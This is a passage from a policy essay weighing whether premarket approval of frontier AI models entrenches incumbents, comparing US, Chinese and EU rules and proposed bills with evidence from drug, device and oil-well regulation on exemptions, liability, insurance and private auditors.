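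Rivals had a chance to win customers from Anthropic, though probably a small one. Customers who lost access to Fable could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Google's models, but they could also stay with Anthropic, whose older models remained on sale throughout. None of the companies has published figures showing how many customers switched or whether they came back.

The exclusion of open models gives smaller and Chinese developers a more lasting advantage, at least on paper, because companies that make open models face no 30-day wait. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expects a boost for Chinese companies that the administration "probably" doesn't want. The government could still cancel that boost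 by making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches or by putting Chinese labs on a trade blacklist, both of which officials have considered.

Nolan reports that some makers of open models fear the exclusion will lead customers to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Carpenter and colleagues modelled the same mechanism for drugs, where approval creates demand, but here small firms can't apply. The fear seems premature because the government publishes no list of reviewed models for buyers to consult.

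Influence over the rules may matter more. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, but the White House wouldn't say who had seen the document. After its shutdown, Anthropic promised the government early access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the testers, dedicated research teams and significant computing power. A company worth hundreds of billions can afford this. If officials come to expect the same from every company, these commitments will work like a fixed cost of approval.

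Early access could also favour large customers. About 20 companies had OpenAI's best model 13 days before their competitors. One head start of that length hardly matters, but under the framework it could happen with each covered release.

Controls on AI releases have not yet produced evidence about market concentration. There have been two interventions, both in one summer, and researchers can't separate their effect on market shares from that of the new models arriving every few weeks. There is also little evidence about safety. Fable came back with a better filter against one technique, and GPT-5.6 had two more weeks of testing, but no account of what those tests found has been published. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme can miss risks if big developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model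 is narrow, or if the review is too short.

### China: registration before launch

China's system is closer to ordinary premarket approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Companies that use a model only internally don't need to register, and apps built on a registered model go through a simpler local procedure.

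The company does much of the testing itself, following a technical standard from February 2024. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content that the state forbids to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. This pair of refusal requirements is unusual because it limits both of the regulator's possible errors, allowing harmful answers and blocking acceptable ones, so a chatbot that refused everything would fail.

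Registration delayed releases at first. Baidu had offered its Ernie Bot to invited users since March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when the first group of services completed registration. Registrations then grew quickly. The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

Both large companies and start-ups seem to have been able to register. The first group included Baidu and ByteDance, but also three start-ups, Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was only a few months old. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, became one of the best-known Chinese developers. So many new companies can enter a market that requires registration, at least where they can afford to run the test. It is unknown whether more would have entered without the rule, since it applied to all public services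 at once. The number of registrations is also a poor measure of concentration, because one popular chatbot can have more users than 300 registered services put together.

The Chinese record is also limited as a guide to safety, because much of the standard concerns what a chatbot says, and a good part of that is censorship. Passing it is therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone attack a hospital's computers.

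### The European Union: duties without permission

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk uses separately. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer does not need approval before releasing the model, but the Commission can investigate afterwards and ultimately have it withdrawn.

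Developers that publish their models openly are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. The American exclusion of open models is somewhat similar, but it also covers the most powerful ones.

High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, face something closer to approval, because the maker must show before sale that the system meets the law's requirements. For most uses the maker does this assessment itself, but an outside body has to check some products, including many medical devices. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for one group of systems, including hiring software, and from August 2027 for systems built into regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Europe also postponed its device rules before their effects could be seen.

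The Act gives small firms simpler paperwork, lower assessment fees, and priority in the "sandboxes" where companies can try out systems under a regulator's supervision. It also sets lower maximum fines for them. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can owe up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the maximum is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would owe at most €300,000. The lower fines do little to reduce the cost of complying.

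### What Congress might do instead

Both think tanks want Congress to replace the administration's improvised powers with a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is the most detailed attempt. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, describes three levels of duty.

Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time the model is released, and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and an entry in a public register. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion, would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body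 licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions are enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test similar to the FDA's for drugs.

The bill therefore licenses those who check AI developers rather than the developers themselves. It also puts the heaviest costs on the companies with the most revenue to spread them over. To take an invented figure, if verification cost $60 million over three years, that would be at most 1.2% of a very large developer's revenue but more than the entire revenue of a company just over the $50 million line. The scheme has a gap, though, because each level requires both revenue and spending. A lab that had raised and spent $5 billion but had nothing on sale would stay at the lowest level, with no audit.

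The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule as computing gets cheaper, but apparently couldn't lower them if models below 10²⁶ became dangerous.

Other bills go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and forbid them to deploy a model if they didn't. On the questions that matter most for entry, the American proposals and the rules already in force compare like this:

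| | Must a developer go through a check before release? | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, August 2026 | Officially no | Government, if the developer volunteers | Nobody under the order, but Commerce has used export controls | Secret |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No, but it must publish a report | Developer, with an auditor or IVO for bigger firms | Secretary of Commerce, for a limited time | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending |
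| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes | Department of Energy | The law itself, for firms that don't take part | 10²⁶ operations |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | Developer | Commission, after release | Stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| China, public services | Yes | Company, then the regulator | Cyberspace Administration | None based on computing power |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have changed the events of June. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, including one a company uses only internally, after finding an imminent risk that it would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order and what the developer must do to end it. The developer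 could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

On Anthropic's account, a trick that also worked on a small, older model wouldn't have met that standard. But the bill requires this procedure only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration that justified an export control on other national security grounds might still be able to switch a model off by letter.

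## Can approval rules protect safety without protecting incumbents?

Approval favours incumbents by adding a fixed cost, delaying new products and rewarding firms that already know the regulator. Lawmakers can reduce all three effects without abolishing approval, but each method involves a trade-off.

### Exempting small firms

The simplest choice is to exempt small firms or give them lighter duties, as the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would. This removes the fixed cost for the firms it burdens most.

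Exempting small firms is safe only if they do little harm, and in Texas oil and gas drilling they did much of it. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, ranked the state's producers by size for 1990 to 2001. The smallest firms together produced 20% of the oil and gas but accounted for 95% of rule violations, 40% of blowouts (when drillers lose control of a well's pressure) and nearly all "orphan" wells, which are left unplugged when a firm closes. Small firms probably own more wells per barrel produced, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a rule that exempted them would have missed most of the violations and orphan wells.

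A sudden threshold also gives firms a reason to stop growing. Suppose a $2 million yearly audit applies to firms with revenue above $50 million, and a firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. At $49 million it earns $4.9 million. Once its revenue passes $50 million, it earns less than that until revenue reaches $69 million. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that many more firms had 49 employees than 50. A regulator could avoid this sudden cost by charging, say, 4% of revenue above $50 million until the firm pays the full $2 million, and covering the rest of the auditor's bill.

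Approval rules could also base their tiers on danger instead of size. The Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) reports that Utah now requires more financial security from companies with many low-producing or at-risk wells, while lower-risk companies can keep paying less. The FDA's device classes work similarly. But the regulator has to know in advance which products are dangerous, which is easier for oil wells than for AI models.

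### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose basing the threshold for AI regulation on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave the requirements open. Companies might only have to publish information about their tests, or they might face oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's.

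Part of their case is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it had learned to reason at length before answering. The 10²⁶ threshold in California's failed 2024 bill would almost certainly have missed it. Compute is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include things such as failed training runs or the compute used to generate training data, and companies could arrange their work to stay under the threshold. If the law instead covered models that had shown dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

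Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. It might let a rival state steal its methods, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together than any one of them is alone. They compare a developer to a bank, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. Rules for companies also avoid the question of when an updated model counts as a new one, since a company could report at fixed intervals and whenever it makes a major decision.

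Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so start-ups would pay nothing and the largest developers would bear the cost. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but they think this would be obvious in such a small group. They are more concerned that rules for the biggest spenders wouldn't be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons. They admit that they have no very good answer to this, but suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Their approach therefore suits dangers that only the largest developers can create, and it will protect people less as those abilities become cheaper.

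### Published standards and review dates

Newcomers can learn from a published standard what incumbents have learned from experience. A published standard also saves time, as Stern found for medical devices. The plan in *Certified Safe* would give developers less notice, because they would learn the requirements only during training. But once a test is published, firms may build products to pass it, and an AI developer can train a model on its questions. A regulator can limit this by publishing what it measures and the pass mark but keeping the questions secret.

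A regulator can also set a date for deciding whether a type of product still needs approval. Rogers's finding that lighter rules worked better for older types of device supports this, though the estimates of the ages at which they became safe are imprecise. Without a date, the decision may wait until a company asks. A company that has paid for approval has little reason to ask, because the change would let its rivals enter the market cheaply. Since 2016, American law has required the FDA to consider at least every five years which moderate-risk devices no longer need a 510(k), but this doesn't cover devices on the PMA route.

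Reviews take staff time and can fall far behind schedule, as the EPA's review of old pesticides did, so the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the approval requirement ends automatically, an overworked agency could accidentally deregulate a dangerous product. If the requirement continues, the delay protects incumbents, but that is the less harmful mistake when the product could kill many people.

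### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator can approve a product, monitor how it performs and withdraw approval if the evidence turns out to be bad, while courts make the firm pay for harm. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model how to combine these tools.

In the model, a product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. The firm pays for tests, whose results are public. It gives up if the estimated chance that the product is good falls low enough, and starts selling if the chance rises high enough. Use then produces more evidence, and the product stays on sale unless the chance falls below a third threshold. The firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without rules it would start selling immediately and never stop.

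Liability alone solves this problem if the firm collects the whole benefit of a good product. Suppose the firm earns 10 a year whether the product is good or bad. A good product is worth 10 to society, and a bad one costs society 20 after counting the firm's profit, so the harm to everyone else is 30. If the firm has to pay for all of that harm, it loses 20 on a bad product, the same as society does, and its incentives match society's.

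Now suppose a good product is worth 40 to society because, like a vaccine, it also protects people who didn't buy it. If the chance that it is good is 50%, keeping it on sale is worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 20 = 10 a year to society. Under full liability, the firm expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so it is likely to withdraw the product even though people would be better off having it. A court could cut the payment from 30 to 15. The firm would then gain 10 from a good product or lose 5 on a bad one, a quarter of what society gains or loses, and it would withdraw at the right time. But with so little at stake, it would test too little before sale.

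Approval before sale, with the power to withdraw it later, is better than liability when a good product brings large benefits that its maker can't charge for, because the regulator can require evidence without taking away the profits that pay for the testing. When these benefits are small, Henry and colleagues find that approval and liability work best together, because liability discourages firms from spending too long testing poor products. When the benefits are large, they would drop liability and set more lenient standards for approval and withdrawal, since the firm might otherwise not test enough.

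The model has only one firm, so it can't show how these rules affect competition. It also assumes that the firm can pay any damages. Liability would work less well on a firm that couldn't, which strengthens the case for approval. The model also assumes that harm builds up while the product is on sale. Henry and colleagues point out that if harm comes in a single event, liability can't get the firm to withdraw the product in time. Withdrawal can also be costly in itself. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision because undoing it would cost too much.

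Regulating products only after they go on sale can also discourage firms from looking for dangers beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only once a product is on the market and can't fine a firm without proof of harm. If the regulator allows products whose risks are unknown, the only result of finding a danger is a fine. If it bans such products and imposes the largest possible fine for a known danger, a firm that investigates may keep its product on sale but makes no profit. Either way, the firm doesn't investigate. Requiring approval before sale avoids this because a firm can't sell a product it hasn't tested.

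Protecting a monopolist wouldn't necessarily produce more safety research either. When firms compete for the whole market, each spends less on finding dangers than a monopolist would, but Figueroa and colleagues show that the firms may spend more in total. For example, if a monopolist had a 30% chance of finding a particular danger and three competitors each had an independent 15% chance, at least one competitor would find it 39% of the time.

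### Compulsory insurance

Regulators can require a firm to insure against harm it couldn't pay for. Texas required this of some oil and gas producers in 1991, and a 2001 law extended the requirement to all of them. Most bought a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state for damage that a bankrupt producer leaves behind. A firm with up to ten wells could meet the requirement with a $25,000 bond. An insurer might charge a safe, solvent firm 2% of that amount a year, or $500, and a risky one 15%, or $3,750.

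Each firm had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, and the renewal dates were spread across 2002 for reasons unrelated to safety. Boomhower found that the rule made about 6% of producers leave, on top of the roughly 9% that would normally leave in a year. It made about 12% of the smallest two-fifths of firms leave but did not affect the largest fifth. The firms that left had committed 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed. Among the smaller firms that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%.

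Drilling also became safer. Blowouts fell by 44% relative to the number of wells being drilled, and the share of departing firms that left orphan wells roughly halved. These comparisons of the years before and after the law are weaker evidence than the figures on departures, but blowouts didn't drop as suddenly in neighbouring Louisiana. Blowouts also fell among the firms that stayed, so losing the worst firms explains only part of the improvement. In the published version of the study, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell noticeably at small producers but not at large ones.

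So insurance also favoured large firms, but most small ones survived, and a careful small firm could get a low price if an insurer would cover it. Some firms can't find one. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026) describes a small company, M&K Oil, that couldn't find anyone to underwrite a $25,000 bond and had to put up the cash. If M&K could have earned 10% on that money, the deposit cost it $2,500 a year, five times the $500 premium. Wyoming has since created a shared bonding pool. A pool keeps small firms in the market, but if it doesn't charge risky members more, careful members subsidize them.

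The required cover is often far too small. Under the 2001 rules, a Texas company with more than 100 wells could cover them all with a $250,000 bond, or less than $2,500 a well. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars*, puts the average cost of plugging an orphan well there at $55,629 in 2026, when 3,632 wells were waiting for the state to plug them. Jacqueline Ho, in *Managing Environmental Liability*, found that bonds in 11 of 13 states were too small to cover the average cost. In 2013, an oil train exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and causing about $200 million of damage. The railway had $25 million of insurance and went bankrupt. A requirement high enough to cover such a disaster would exclude many more small firms, and insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

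### Private reviewers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators for AI. The government would set the outcomes, and each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving those outcomes, and the government would check their results and could revoke their licences. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations are a version of this idea for the largest developers. A newcomer could benefit from hiring a reviewer that had already checked other models, much as a small drug company benefits from hiring a contract research organisation.

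But reviewers can also compete by being lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The state limited what stations could charge, which left them less room to compete on price. AI reviewers might have more to lose from a reputation for leniency than garages, since a bad approval could be widely reported. But a reviewer that earned most of its income from one large developer would find it hard to fail that developer's model.

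Letting a company review itself is worse. Henry and colleagues cite a 2015 audit that found one aircraft manufacturer had approved about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft, using authority delegated by the FAA.

A better answer is to stop companies from choosing and paying their reviewers. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The drawback is that reviewers can't win customers by offering better methods, and encouraging that competition was a main purpose of Hadfield and Clark's market.

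### When harm would be rare, large or irreversible

Some of these choices depend on learning from harm after it occurs, which works well for a faulty wheelchair but badly for a product that might cause a catastrophe.

| Design choice | Main cost to safety | Does it suit rare, large or irreversible harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempting small firms | Misses small firms with dangerous products | Only if small firms can't cause the harm |
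| Rules for the largest developers | Misses cheaper models as they catch up | Yes, while only large developers can cause the harm |
| Published standards | Firms may build to the test | Yes, if the test questions are secret |
| Scheduled review | May lift a rule too early | Yes, if approval continues until the regulator decides |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Acts only after a product is in use | Only as a backup |
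| Liability | Weak when a firm can't pay | Only as a backup |
| Compulsory insurance | Cover is often far below the worst case | Only as a backup |
| Private reviewers | May compete by being lenient | Yes, if developers don't choose or pay them |

Rare harm is hard to control by any method, including approval. If a product causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not seeing one. Testers therefore have to look for what would lead to a disaster, such as a model's ability to design a dangerous virus. If the harm is also large, court awards and insurance may not be able to cover it. If it is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, withdrawing the product comes too late.

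Approval before sale has the strongest case under these conditions, if it applies only to products that could cause that kind of harm, whatever the size of the firm. A dangerous AI model may also need approval before its developer uses it internally. The regulator would need the power to stop a product without waiting for proof, which Figueroa and colleagues favour when the expected harm is large.

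A small firm with such a product shouldn't be exempt, but the public could help pay for its tests. In the model by Henry and colleagues, a regulator that could subsidise testing without limit would get the best possible result. They note that in practice someone has to finance the subsidy, and firms have to be honest about what their products are worth and what the tests cost. Even so, a subsidy would reduce the largest fixed cost of approval without lowering the standard the product has to meet.
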